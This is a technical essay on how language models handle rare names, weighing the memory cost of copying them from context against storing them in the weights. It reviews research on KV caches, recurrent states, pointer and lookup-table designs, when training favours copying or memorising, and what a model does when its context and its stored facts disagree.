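Storing a name in the weights uses memory permanently, even if nobody asks about that person. Copying the name uses hardly any weights, but the model has to keep the text it has read in a form that attention can search. Transformers do this with a key-value cache. Every attention layer computes a key and a value for each token, and the model saves them so that it doesn't have to recompute them when later tokens attend to them. The cache grows with every token the model reads or writes.

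### The memory behind each token

Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion weights, shows how large the cache gets. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), it has 32 layers, each with 8 key-value heads. A key or value consists of 128 numbers, and a number usually takes 16 bits, or 2 bytes. One token therefore needs

$$2 \times 32 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2 \text{ bytes} = 131{,}072 \text{ bytes} = 128 \text{ KiB}$$

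where the first 2 counts the key and the value. The model's vocabulary has 128,000 tokens, so 17 bits are enough to say which token it is. The cache uses about 62,000 times as many.

Copying a name from context therefore takes far more memory than storing it in the weights. One mention of Veldrakis takes 384 KiB. If the surname carries 24 bits of information, storing it at 2 bits per weight would take the equivalent of 12 weights, or 24 bytes.

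Most of the cache serves heads that do things other than copy names. A single induction head in this model would need 512 bytes per token, for one key and one value. In Mistral-7B, Oskin found that induction and copying together received about 6% of attention, not counting the attention that heads put on uninformative tokens when they have nothing to retrieve.

Copying can still save memory because the cache is temporary. The 384 KiB is used only while the model processes a text that mentions Marta, and the next text can reuse the space. A stored name takes up space in the weights of every running copy of the model. Since all names share one copying circuit, only the people in the current text add to the memory that copying uses.

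The saving is less clear on a busy server. Many users can share one set of weights, but each needs a separate cache for their text. Godey and Artzi measured 102 GB of cache for an ordinary model with 1.7 billion weights when it processed 128 texts of about 4,000 tokens at once. The weights take about 3.4 GB. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single text of 131,072 tokens, the longest it was trained on, needs 16 GiB of cache, about as much as its weights. The model must also read the cache for every token it writes, which slows it down.

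### What a fixed-size state can hold

Recurrent models avoid this growth by summarising everything they have read in a state of fixed size. The price is that they must eventually forget. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, proved a limit for any such model. Suppose the text consists of $L$ tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of $D$, and the state can take $|S|$ different values. The chance that the model fails to reproduce the text exactly satisfies

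$$\text{err} > 1 - \frac{|S|}{D^L}$$

Once the model has finished reading, its output depends only on its state. Each state can therefore lead to only one copy, so the model can reproduce at most $|S|$ of the $D^L$ possible texts. Adding weights doesn't raise this limit, which depends only on how much the model can carry forward from the text.

A small fixed-size state can in principle store a long passage. Jelassi and colleagues point out that a state of 1,000 32-bit numbers has room for about 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. That state takes up 4,000 bytes, whereas Llama 3.1 8B would use 250 MiB of cache for the same number of tokens. But trained models don't seem to use a fixed state that efficiently.

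Jelassi and colleagues compared Pythia transformers with Mamba, a recurrent design, at sizes from 410 million to 2.8 billion weights. They gave the models a phone book of invented entries and asked for one person's number. With 70 or more entries, the smallest transformer did better than the largest Mamba model, even though the Mamba models were slightly better at predicting ordinary text. The larger Mamba models also copied passages badly, even when their states had enough bits to store the text. Shuffling the words worsened their copying more than the transformers', presumably because shuffled text is harder to compress.

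The order of question and text makes a large difference for recurrent models. Jelassi and colleagues trained small models to find a short string in a text and output what followed it. The recurrent models succeeded at every length tested when they were given the string before the text, but failed on longer texts when they were given it afterwards. If a question about Marta comes before the article, the model can keep what the article says about her and discard the rest, whereas if the question comes afterwards, the model has to select what to keep without it.

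An earlier study, *Zoology*, found a similar gap in models that mix tokens with convolutions instead of attention. An attention model with 70 million weights was better at recalling pairings from earlier in a text than a convolutional model with 1.4 billion.

### How a fixed state stores a pairing

Many newer recurrent models use linear attention, which keeps a matrix $S$ in place of the cache. One version, DeltaNet, updates it at each token by

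$$S_t = S_{t-1}\left(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top\right) + \beta_t v_t k_t^\top, \qquad o_t = S_t q_t$$

Here $k_t$, $v_t$ and $q_t$ are the key, value and query, $o_t$ is the output and $\beta_t$ sets how strongly the model writes. The first term erases what the matrix holds under the key, and the second writes the new value there. If $\beta_t$ is 1 and the key has length 1, a query equal to that key then returns exactly $v_t$. This gives DeltaNet a natural way to change a variable's value, which is difficult for transformers.

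Forgetting comes from interference between keys. Writing under one key leaves the values under another unchanged only if the two keys are at right angles, and a 64-dimensional space can hold at most 64 keys that are all at right angles to each other. Each new pairing beyond that number disturbs some of the old ones. The matrix works like the simple store of facts in weights described earlier, except that the model fills it while reading and clears it for the next text.

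Larson (2026), in *Constant-Memory Recall*, trained a DeltaNet variant with 14 million weights to remember 32 new pairings per text. Its state, stored in two matrices, took up 32 KiB, and it picked the right answer from the 32 candidates 99.95% of the time. Adding repeated filler until the text was 1,798 tokens long made almost no difference to accuracy, since filler adds no pairings. A full cache for the small transformer in the same study would take about 7 MiB at that length, but this isn't a fair comparison of efficiency because the transformer never learned the task, for reasons Larson couldn't establish. The recurrent model also used far more memory than the task requires, since choosing correctly among 32 candidates 32 times takes at most 160 bits and its state had 262,144.

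*Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* finds that, in larger language models, the number of pairings a model can recall grows roughly in proportion to the size of its state. Adding weights without enlarging the state made comparatively little difference. Training directly on recall produced much better recall than ordinary language modelling. Changing only the last 20% of training also improved recall, with the same state size and number of training tokens. Part of the weakness of recurrent models therefore comes from their training, but recalling more names still requires a larger state.

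### Attention in a few layers

Most recent designs of this kind are hybrids, which combine recurrent layers with some ordinary attention layers. *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) gives the example of Qwen3.5, an open model with three recurrent layers for each attention layer. If the attention layers are otherwise unchanged, such a model needs only a quarter of the cache it would need with attention in every layer, though the cache still grows with the length of the text.

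To find out which part remembers the text, the same paper has a hybrid model read a passage, then tests it with a question after resetting only the cache or only the recurrent state. It concludes that the model can't retrieve particular items from the recurrent state. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) finds that the recurrent layers instead help by building the query that the attention layers use to search. For a question about Marta's birthplace, the recurrent layers would help to represent what to look for, and attention would find Tartu.

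This is consistent with Larson's result, because his model had no attention and was trained only on recall. A hybrid model can already retrieve names through its attention layers, so training is less likely to produce a second way of retrieving them.

### A pointer with a small cache

The Copy-Paste Language Models of Godey and Artzi keep the ability to search the whole text while storing much less about each token. They add a pointer to the usual output layer. It compares a query from the current position with one key for every earlier position, using the final vectors of the network, and turns the scores into attention weights $\alpha_t(\tau)$. The probability of copying token $v$ is the total weight on the positions where it occurs:

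$$p_{\text{CP}}(v) = \sum_{\tau \le t \,:\, x_\tau = v} \alpha_t(\tau)$$

The pointer attends directly to the token it will output, so the key at the earlier dra must encode that dra is a good continuation after Vel. This is possible because the lower layers have already combined the two tokens.

A gate decides how much to rely on the pointer. The ordinary output layer has one extra vocabulary entry that means "copy", and its probability is $c_t$. The pointer can also put some of its weight, $s_t$, on a sink, which returns the decision to the ordinary output when no position fits. The final prediction is

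$$p(v) = (1-\lambda_t)\,p_{\text{LM}}(v) + \lambda_t\,p_{\text{CP}}(v), \qquad \lambda_t = c_t(1-s_t)$$

where $p_{\text{LM}}$ is the ordinary prediction. This is close to the pointer model of 2016, but here the gate is known before the model searches the text, so it can skip the search when it isn't going to copy.

Suppose the ordinary output gives dra a probability of 1 in 256 at the second Vel. If $c_t$ is 0.9, $s_t$ is 0.05 and the pointer puts 95% of its remaining weight on the earlier dra, then $\lambda_t$ is 0.855 and the final probability is about 0.81, which reduces the loss from 8 bits to 0.3.

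The memory saving comes from combining the pointer with sliding-window attention, in which each layer attends only to the last 256 tokens. In the version with 1.7 billion weights, the ordinary cache takes 192 KiB per token and the pointer's key takes 4 KiB. For a text of 4,096 tokens, full attention needs 768 MiB. The sliding-window model needs 64 MiB, made up of 48 MiB for the last 256 tokens and 16 MiB for all the pointer's keys. This 12-fold saving grows with the length of the text, to about 27-fold at 16,384 tokens.

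Godey and Artzi report that this model matches an ordinary one with full attention. Their averages on seven standard benchmarks were 62.48% and 62.45%, and the two were close at predicting text. On RULER, a set of tests of long-text abilities, the sliding-window model scored 36.1% at 4,096 tokens, compared with 50.1% for full attention. In the simplest test, it found a single hidden number every time. When the text also contained similar numbers under other labels, its accuracy was 39%, compared with 62% for full attention. When it had to report several numbers, it scored 16.5%, compared with 83%. The pointer seems to find one distinctive item well but to have more trouble keeping Marta's details apart from her colleagues'.

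The pointer also takes over work from induction heads, which probably explains why these models have only 4 of them instead of 13 to 15. But Godey and Artzi attribute most of the improvement in prediction to the pointer's effect on training. The error signal reaches the rest of the network with much less compression through the pointer than through the output layer. When they blocked the signal from the pointer to the layers below in models with 135 million weights, only about a quarter of the improvement remained. A model that predicted single bytes, from a vocabulary of 257, gained nothing from the pointer, as expected if a large vocabulary causes the compression.

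The largest model trained had 1.7 billion weights, so it isn't known whether the benefit lasts at the size of current leading models. In tests on untrained models with 9 and 30 billion weights, the pointer slowed training by less than 1%.

### Bringing the text to the model

When a fact isn't in the text, retrieval can supply it, but this uses extra memory and computation. A 500-token passage takes up 62.5 MiB of cache in Llama 3.1 8B, and the model must process all 500 tokens even if it copies only "Tartu".

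Processing passages in advance avoids repeating that work, but storing the results takes space. At 62.5 MiB each, a million biographies would need about 65 terabytes, while their plain text would need only a few gigabytes. The pointer's keys are much smaller. Godey and Artzi fine-tuned their models to answer questions from documents that only the pointer could search. Even with 500 irrelevant paragraphs added, the models answered 34% to 38% of questions exactly, using a cache 50 times smaller than full attention would need.

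Oskin uses unmodified models and moves most of the cache to the computer's main memory, which is larger and cheaper than the memory on the processor that runs the model. The last 8,192 tokens stay on the processor. Oskin uses an index of rare words to find the earlier sentences relevant to a question and bring back their keys and values. With a text of about 128,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B then attends to about 25,000 tokens at a time and writes about 1.65 times as fast. Its RULER score was 70.8, compared with 69.9 with full attention. On texts of about 32,000 tokens, Mistral-7B scored 67.8, compared with 75.5 with full attention.

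This method suits rare names, because the index matches unusual words like Veldrakis. It is much less suited to descriptions, because a question about "the engineer who built the bridge" shares no rare word with a sentence about Veldrakis. Oskin found that models could follow such descriptions 95% of the time close to the question, but at most 16% of the time in the distant part of a long text. Full attention had the same weakness, even in a model with 70 billion weights.

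### A lookup table as a rival

Another way to make names cheap is to keep them in the trained model but outside its main computation. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, present Engram, a table of learned vectors developed at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. At each position, Engram takes the last two and the last three tokens and applies a fixed formula, called a hash, that turns each group into several addresses in the table. It joins the vectors found there into one vector, $e_t$. A gate then compares this with the residual stream $h_t$:

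$$\alpha_t = \sigma\left(\frac{\text{norm}(h_t)^\top\, \text{norm}(W_K e_t)}{\sqrt d}\right)$$

Here norm rescales a vector to a standard size, $W_K$ is a learned matrix and $\sigma$ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The model multiplies the retrieved information by the gate $\alpha_t$ before adding it to the residual stream, so a value near 0 can suppress an entry that doesn't fit the context. The gate's value was highest at the end of familiar names and phrases, such as "Alexander the Great".

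The table saves computation, because an ordinary model may need several layers to combine the tokens of a name like "Diana, Princess of Wales". It also needs little fast memory. Its addresses depend only on the tokens, so the system can fetch the vectors from main memory while earlier layers are still running. A table with 100 billion weights slowed models with 4 and 8 billion weights by at most 2.8%. *Pooling Engram Conditional Memory in Large Language Models using CXL* (2026) proposes keeping the table in a memory pool outside the processors.

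Cheng and colleagues compared 27-billion-weight models with and without 5.7 billion of those weights in the table. The table raised accuracy on trivia questions from 48.8% to 50.7%. On PopQA, which has many questions about obscure people and things, accuracy rose only from 19.2% to 19.4%. Enlarging the table to 18.5 billion weights raised PopQA accuracy to 21.2%. A table that takes little compute to read evidently doesn't solve the problem of learning from a few documents. A table entry for Veldrakis changes only when training reaches those tokens or others with the same address, so three documents would give it few useful updates.

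With the table switched off after training, the model kept only 29% of its original score on the trivia questions, but 81% to 93% of its scores on reading comprehension. The model had learned to rely on the table, so these drops exaggerate how much it needed one. Still, the difference between them suggests that the table mostly supplied stored facts, while attention supplied facts from the text. The table can also help attention by handling familiar phrases. With it, accuracy at retrieving several items from a long text rose from 84.2% to 97.0%.

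### When storing a fact is cheaper

Common facts take much less memory to store in the weights than in the context. Suppose a model needed 10,000 everyday facts, such as the capitals of countries, at ten tokens each. Putting them in the context would take 100,000 tokens and about 12 GiB of cache in Llama 3.1 8B. At the earlier rate of 3.9 weights per fact, storing them in the weights would take about 39,000 weights, or 78 kilobytes. Users could share one cache of these facts, but the model would still have to search it for every token it generated.

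Retrieving only the fact needed takes less computation than that, but the model has to repeat the work each time. Nobody seems to have published a measured break-even point, though a rough estimate is possible. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes about 6 arithmetic operations per weight for each token, and reading takes about 2. Teaching a fact through 1,000 statements of ten tokens therefore takes 60,000 operations per weight. Reading a retrieved passage of 500 tokens takes 1,000, so storing the fact in the weights takes less computation overall after 60 uses. If retrieval supplied only one sentence of ten tokens, it would take 3,000 uses to reach that point.

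These figures could be off by a large factor. A big model may learn a fact from fewer statements, and facts about famous people appear in the training text anyway, so learning them takes little extra compute. A widely used model would probably pass either threshold for Dante's birthplace but might never reach either one for Marta's.

Facts that matter in many different contexts are worth storing even when few people ask for them directly. A model may need a fact as a step towards something else, as when it processes "Alice lives in the capital of France" and has to supply Paris. If every such step required a search, the model would have to stop repeatedly, and it would first have to detect that a fact was missing.

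## When does training produce copying, and when memorising?

According to the efficiency argument, a model that can copy names will store fewer of them. So far the case for this rests on the calculation that copying reduces the reward for memorising, which does not establish that trained models store less. Most of the evidence on whether they do comes from artificial tasks in which copying and memorising both give the right answer, so researchers can see which one a model uses.

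### Data that favour copying

Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained transformers to label handwritten characters from Omniglot, a dataset of 1,623 characters with 20 drawings of each. A training sequence showed eight characters, each followed by its label, and then a ninth for the model to label. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so the model could memorise the labels. In "bursty" sequences, the ninth character also appeared three times among the first eight, so the model could instead find an earlier appearance and copy its label. In the running example, the character corresponds to Vel and its label to dra.

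After training, separate tests measured copying and recall. The copying test used unfamiliar characters and randomly assigned them the labels 0 and 1 for each sequence, so guessing would be right half the time. In the recall test, the model had to give the label of a familiar character that was absent from the context, and guessing would be right about once in 1,600 times.

The standard model had 12 layers and a residual stream of 64 dimensions. Copying improved as the share of bursty sequences rose. It also improved as the number of characters grew from 100 to 1,600, and again at 12,800, which included rotated and flipped images. Recall got worse with both changes. Fewer exposures per character don't fully explain the decline, because the model with 1,600 characters was still much worse at recall than models with fewer characters after the same number of exposures to each.

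In those experiments every character was equally common. Chan and colleagues then made a character's frequency fall with its rank $x$ as $x^{-\alpha}$, using 12,800 characters and 90% bursty sequences. With $\alpha = 0$, the model copied but recalled nothing. With $\alpha = 1$, which is close to the distribution of words in natural languages, it copied well and also recalled the labels of the ten most common characters, which make up about 29% of the data. With a much stronger skew, it stopped copying. It did not recall the rare characters' labels better than chance at any value of $\alpha$.

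This matches the efficiency argument, in which the model stores common items in its weights and copies rare ones from the context. But "rare" here meant every character outside the ten most common. If the test covered those characters evenly, a model that had memorised the next 90 most common would have scored less than 1%, which is hard to tell from chance.

The result also doesn't show that copying kept the rare labels out of the weights. Chan and colleagues trained recurrent networks of the same size on the same kind of data, and these networks never learned to copy. They were also worse than the transformer at recall, though one might expect them to have memorised more if copying displaces storage. The comparison is weak because the architectures differ in many other ways.

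### Copying that fades

Chan and colleagues trained for about 500,000 steps. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained for up to 50 million. They made every sequence bursty, so a model could solve the whole task by copying alone. Learning to copy still did not stop the model from memorising. Accuracy on the copying test rose and then declined, while recall slowly improved and the training loss kept falling.

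Deeper models lost the ability to copy at about the same rate. More characters made copying last longer, even when the total number of images stayed the same. A moderate skew in frequency delayed both the rise and the decline of copying. Copying also faded, and sooner, when Singh and colleagues replaced the images with token embeddings from Meta's LLaMA models, grouped into 3,200 classes of five tokens.

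Their suggested explanation is that some attention weight always goes to the wrong positions, so copying leaves a little loss that memorising can remove. In the worked example of an induction head, the loss was still 0.4 bits with 95% of the attention on the right position.

L2 regularisation, a penalty on large weights, seemed to prevent the decline. This suggests that the copying circuit needs smaller weights than the memorised labels do, which fits the efficiency argument that penalising large weights favours copying. The penalty worked when Singh and colleagues applied it only to the feed-forward layers or only to the image encoder, but not when they applied it only to the attention layers, as one would expect if the labels were stored outside attention. However, the models that kept copying this way recalled little or nothing.

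Models with a wider residual stream copied better at their peak and lost the ability more slowly. When the training data allowed only one method, extra width helped recall but didn't consistently help copying. Singh and colleagues conclude that width probably reduced competition between the two methods for space in the residual stream.

### Memorising that still needs the context

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, examined what replaces copying when it fades. Their model had two attention layers with eight heads each and no feed-forward layers. It learned 12,800 characters from sequences with two labelled characters and a third to label. Four tests distinguished the possible methods:

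| Test | What the context contains | What a correct answer requires |
|---|---|---|
| New labels | The same character with an unfamiliar label | Copying |
| No help | Neither the character nor its label | Recall alone |
| Label only | The right label, next to a different character | Recall, possibly helped by the context |
| Swapped labels | Two familiar characters with each other's labels | Copying gives the swapped label, recall the trained one |

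By the end of training, the model scored 98.7% on the label-only test but barely above chance when the correct label was not in the context. It had memorised which label belonged to which character, but could use this knowledge only to choose between labels in the context. Singh and colleagues call this context-constrained in-weights learning.

This makes the earlier recall scores harder to interpret. A test without the label in the context would miss nearly everything this model had stored, so a low score on such a test is weak evidence that a model's weights store little. The same could happen with names. A language model might be unable to produce Veldrakis from a description of Marta, yet pick it correctly from a list of surnames.

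The two methods also share part of their circuitry. While the model copied, heads in the first layer attended to the previous token, as in a standard induction circuit. As copying faded, they began to attend to their own positions instead. The second layer did much the same thing throughout, attending to a label and copying it to the output. Singh and colleagues confirmed this by putting the finished model's second layer into models from earlier in training. The swap hardly changed the behaviour of models from after the circuit first formed.

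Copying can be easier to learn when it shares a layer with memorising. When labels were shuffled for every sequence, so that only copying worked, a new model went a long time without improving. A new model given the second layer of one that had ended up memorising learned quickly. But a model that had already fully learned to memorise didn't go on to learn copying, even on data that allowed both.

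An earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, helps to explain the plateau. The researchers trained a two-layer model on 50 characters and five labels, shuffled for each sequence. They identified three parts of the circuit: recording the previous token, matching it with the current one, and copying the attended label to the output. During training, they supplied some parts in perfect form and let the model learn the rest. The model learned each part smoothly when it had the other two. When it had to learn all three, each was of little use without the others, so the loss stayed flat and then fell suddenly. The model learned to match more slowly when there were more characters, and to copy more slowly when there were more labels. Since an invented surname adds no new tokens, it shouldn't make the copying step harder.

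The 2025 study extends this picture to two competing circuits with a simplified loss:

$$\mathcal L = \left(\lVert a^* \otimes b^* \otimes c^* - a \otimes b \otimes c\rVert^2 + \mu\right)\,\lVert d^* \otimes b^* \otimes c^* - d \otimes b \otimes c\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\lVert a \otimes d\rVert^2$$

Each letter is a vector representing part of a circuit, and a star marks its ideal value. The product $\otimes$ multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the others, so a circuit works only if all its parts are right. Copying needs $a$, memorising needs $d$, and both need $b$ and $c$. The number $\mu$ represents the loss that remains even when copying is at its best, and the last term penalises having both $a$ and $d$. In the simulation, $d$ had 160 entries and the other vectors 20 each, which made memorising slower to learn. Copying formed first and then gave way to memorising, as in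 the real model. With $\mu = 0$, copying has no lasting disadvantage, so the method that forms first stays.

To reduce this disadvantage in the real task, Singh and colleagues used the same drawing of a character in the context and in the question, instead of two different drawings. Copying then persisted in the two-layer model and showed no sign of fading in a 12-layer model. Recurring names resemble this version of the task because the second Vel is the same token as the first. A fact restated in different words is more like two drawings of one character.

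### Thresholds in the training data

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) studied how much variety in the training data copying needs to last. They trained a two-layer model on sequences from $K$ different Markov chains. Each chain is a table of the probabilities of moving between 10 states, and has 90 independent numbers. The model can predict the next state by memorising the $K$ tables and working out which one produced the sequence. Or it can use an induction head, which also works for chains the model has never seen.

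The outcome depended on two thresholds, $K_1^*$ and $K_2^*$:

| Number of chains | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Below $K_1^*$ | Memorises the tables without forming the induction circuit |
| Between $K_1^*$ and $K_2^*$ | Forms the induction circuit, then switches to memorising |
| Above $K_2^*$ | Keeps using the induction circuit |

Gibson and colleagues attribute the lower threshold to a race between the circuits. Near the upper threshold, the time before memorising takes over grows roughly as $(K_2^* - K)^{-2}$, so halving the distance to the threshold makes the induction circuit last about four times as long. They propose that above this threshold the model can't reliably encode and retrieve the tables. Houliston and colleagues found a similar change in a small model, which switched from memorising facts to using a general rule for database queries once there were about 1,000 facts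 to learn.

These results support part of the efficiency argument, since copying lasts when there is too much to store. But with enough capacity and training, the model memorises the tables even though it can already predict well without them. Marta's surname might therefore stay out of the weights because it is too rare to learn or there is no room for it, rather than because the model can copy it.

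*Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) addresses why copying appears suddenly. In that paper, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues analyse a single attention layer with one head, trained to output the token before each position. This is the job of the previous-token head, or half of an induction circuit. They describe the attention pattern over a sequence of length $L$ as a mixture:

$$G = c_1\,\frac{\mathbf 1}{L} + c_G\,\frac{G^*}{\sqrt L}$$

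Here $\mathbf 1$ is a matrix of ones, which spreads attention evenly, and $G^*$ attends only to the previous token. With ordinary softmax attention, the theory predicts that $c_G$ will jump from low to high at about 300 training sequences, and models trained in the usual way also showed a sudden drop in loss. With linear attention, the previous-token pattern began to appear at about the same point but was clear only by 800 sequences. The figure of 300 is specific to this small task. Because the tokens were random, there was nothing to memorise, so the theory explains why copying starts suddenly but not what determines whether a model copies or memorises.

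For natural language, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2026), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found a formula for when induction heads appear. If each training update uses $B$ texts of $C$ tokens, the heads begin to form after about

$$N = e^{13.26}\,B^{0.63}\,C^{0.38}$$

tokens. For 16 texts of 1,024 tokens this gives 46 million tokens, and for 1,024 texts of 2,048 tokens about 820 million. The predictions had a correlation of 0.986 with the observed values, in models with 50 million to 7 billion weights. Model size made no significant difference.

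Aoyama and colleagues also varied how much repetition a two-layer model saw over a billion tokens of web text. Induction heads didn't form when the context was 16 tokens or shorter, or when only 30% of the training texts contained a repeated pair of tokens, but they did form at 40%. Further repetition made the heads stronger but didn't make them start forming noticeably earlier. In artificial data, the outcome depended mainly on how often pairs recurred and roughly how often the first token was followed by the same second one. Ordinary documents repeat enough pairs for copying to develop long before a model could have learned most rare facts.

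### Models trained to look facts up

Lookup masking, which leaves retrieved facts out of the loss, provides evidence from real text. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, used it to train models on about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia, with a database of 54.6 million facts. (Later work calls these *limited* memory language models.) They compared each one with an ordinary model of the same size trained on the same articles, and then switched off the database. The results for models with 382 million weights were:

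| | Claims in biographies that were supported | Statements completed correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 14.0% | 52.0% |
| Lookup model with database | 31.9% | 58.1% |
| Lookup model without database | 12.8% | 38.5% |

The biography test, FActScore, splits a generated biography into separate claims and checks each against a trusted source. In the other test, the model completes a short statement that is missing a fact, and its answer counts as correct if the fact appears in the first five words it generates.

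Without the database, the lookup model completed 13.5 percentage points fewer statements than the ordinary model, which suggests that it had stored less. The difference in biographies was only 1.2 points, but the ordinary model got so few claims right that there was little room for a drop. Part of either difference could also be because the lookup model had trained with a database it no longer had. It still completed 38.5% of statements, so masking hadn't removed all its knowledge. The annotation may have missed some facts, and a model can guess others from general patterns.

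In a further experiment, Zhao and colleagues measured storage more directly by fine-tuning models on facts about invented authors and tracking the loss on the values that the database would supply. The loss fell quickly in ordinary training, as the model memorised the values, but stayed high with masking.

The lookup model scored close to the 7-billion-weight Llama 2, which got 34.0% on biographies and 60.5% on statements. Llama 2 has about 18 times as many weights, though it was trained on much broader text than Wikipedia. The lookup model also had its database, so the comparison shows that a small model can give accurate answers when the facts are stored outside its weights. It doesn't show that leaving facts out of the weights helped the model learn anything else. On general language tests, the lookup models did about as well as ordinary models of the same size.

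*Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to general web text, with up to 2.2 billion database entries. In the earlier version, the model has to copy a name such as "Veldrakis" into its query. Here it produces a special marker instead, and the system searches the database using the model's final vector at that position, then inserts the text it finds. Training brings this vector close to the one for a question with the same answer. The vector must distinguish Veldrakis from everyone else. Feldman and colleagues report that their version with 360 million weights predicts text better than an ordinary model of the same size trained on 40 times as much data. On a test of short factual questions, it scored about as well as GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model.

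Neither study tests whether the ability to copy makes a model memorise fewer facts, because masking removes the reward for memorising them whether or not the model can copy. The HAPAX experiment doesn't answer this question either, because it removed part of the reward for memorising names along with the reward for copying them.

### From labels to names

The artificial tasks probably exaggerate how readily memorising replaces copying for rare names. In the 2025 study by Singh and colleagues, memorising had replaced copying after about 20 million sequences. By then, the model had labelled each of the 12,800 characters about 1,560 times on average. A surname found in three training documents might appear only 30 times. Famous names appear often enough for memorising to replace copying, but they are worth memorising anyway.

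Copying also doesn't seem to disappear from language models overall. In Olsson and colleagues' models, the benefit of a longer context stayed roughly constant after induction heads had formed. Language has several of the features that preserved copying in the artificial tasks, including exact repetition, many rare items and a skewed distribution. But an average over all tokens could hide changes for particular names. A model might first copy a famous surname from context and later recall it from memory.

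When every sequence in the label tasks is bursty, the model can always copy the label from context, which favours copying more than ordinary text does. In an article, the model can't copy the first mention of Veldrakis, so memorising her name still helps somewhat with prediction.

### A direct test

A direct test would be to train two models on the same passages and vary only whether the names could be copied. Each invented person would have ten short passages, and each passage would give the person's first name and job before the surname, so that a model could in principle recall the surname. One model would train on all ten passages as a single text, so it could copy the surname at every mention after the first. The other would train on the same passages spread over ten texts, each with passages about nine other people, so it would have no earlier mention of the surname to copy. Each name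 would appear equally often for both models, in the same training updates, and every token would count towards the loss. Both models would also train on enough ordinary text to develop induction heads.

After training, both models would be asked for each surname given only the first name and job. A separate test would offer several surnames to choose from, to detect knowledge that a model can use only with help from the context. In the earlier calculation for ten mentions in one document, copying left about 36% of the training signal for the last two tokens of Veldrakis. If recall depends only on the total signal, the model trained on joined passages would need nearly three times as many passages to remember her surname equally well. If the two models recalled the names equally well, the ability to copy would not have taken the place of memorising.

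The same set-up could test whether copying frees capacity for other facts. Each person would also have a birthplace that only one passage states, so neither model could copy it. If copying does free capacity, and the models are too small to store everything, the model trained on the joined passages should memorise more birthplaces. The two models should differ little if they are larger and have capacity to spare.

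## What happens when the context and the weights disagree?

A model that can copy a fact from its context may still answer from its weights. Suppose an article in the context states that Marta Veldrakis was born in Narva, but the model learned a weak association between her and Tartu during training. Copying raises the probability of Narva and recall raises the probability of Tartu, so the answer depends on which effect is larger.

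### A false capital

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, studied this kind of conflict using prompts with false capitals. For example, they told a model that the capital of Poland is London, then asked it for the capital of Poland. The stated answer is London, and the answer stored in the weights is Warsaw. They combined 248 countries with one another's capitals to make 62,992 prompts, and ran them on GPT-2 and Pythia models. Pythia's training text is public, so they could count how often each country and city appears in it.

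The models gave the stored answer more often for countries that appear often in the training text. They were also less likely to repeat the stated city if it was a common one, such as Beijing, than if it was a rare one, such as Palikir, possibly because a strong link between Beijing and China counts against Beijing as the capital of Poland. Larger models, up to 2.8 billion weights, gave the stored answer more often, first for the most frequently mentioned countries and then, as size increased, for rarer ones.

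If the pattern extends to people, a model should nearly always answer questions about Marta from an article in its context, because its stored answer is weak or absent. This extrapolates from countries, and even the least-mentioned country probably appears in far more documents than she does.

Yu and colleagues then looked for attention heads that favour one answer over the other. If $o_h$ is the vector that head $h$ adds to the residual stream at the last position, its direct effect on the choice is

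$$\Delta_h = (w_{\text{London}} - w_{\text{Warsaw}}) \cdot o_h$$

where the $w$ vectors are the fixed output vectors of the two cities. A positive value favours the stated answer. Heads with consistently positive values are called in-context heads, and those with consistently negative values memory heads.

One way to test a head is to multiply its value vectors by a number $\alpha$. Setting $\alpha$ to 1 changes nothing, 0 removes the head's output, and a negative number reverses it. In the model with 1.4 billion weights, setting $\alpha$ to −0.7 for one memory head raised the share of answers taken from the context from 26% to 86.2% and cut the share taken from the weights from 43% to 4%. It also removed the effect of frequency. Strengthening the same head raised the share of answers taken from the weights only to 50%.

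These results show that one head can control the answer to this question, but they exaggerate its normal role because reversing a memory head pushes against the stored answer, which has a larger effect than removing the head. The head is also specialised, since its weights mainly promote geographical words. When Yu and colleagues applied the same scaling to facts from other fields, both stated and stored answers became less common.

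### Suppressing the stated answer

A model can also reach the stored answer by suppressing the copied one. Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, tested GPT-2 small on prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one in 96% of 10,000 cases.

The two heads that most favoured Apple were GPT-2's copy-suppression heads, which lower Google's logit but do little to raise Apple's. Removing both cut the share of true answers from 4.13% to 0.65%. Multiplying their attention to the false answer by five raised the share to 50%. In Pythia-6.9B, the same change to three heads raised the share from 30% to 50%.

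Suppression works only if the model has a stored answer that can take over. If Narva loses probability and Tartu had almost none, the model may name a third city. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) saw this in their replication, *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, when they rewrote the second sentence as a question and strengthened GPT-2's two suppression heads. Only 175 of 4,329 prompts then produced the false answer, but more than 1,300 produced neither the false answer nor the correct one. GPT-2 could answer all of these questions correctly without the false statement, so the problem would presumably be worse for people it knows nothing about.

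The replication also found a mistake in the original data. Ortu and colleagues had meant to include only facts that GPT-2 could complete correctly, but without the false statement in the prompt, its top prediction was correct for only 5,179 of the 10,000. After filtering out the others, Dotsinski and colleagues still got the true answer only 5% of the time when the prompt included the false statement, so the main result holds. But over half of the original prompts were about vehicles or computers, whose names often contain the answer, as in "Microsoft Office 2007". Strengthening the suppression heads worked much better on these subjects than on most others.

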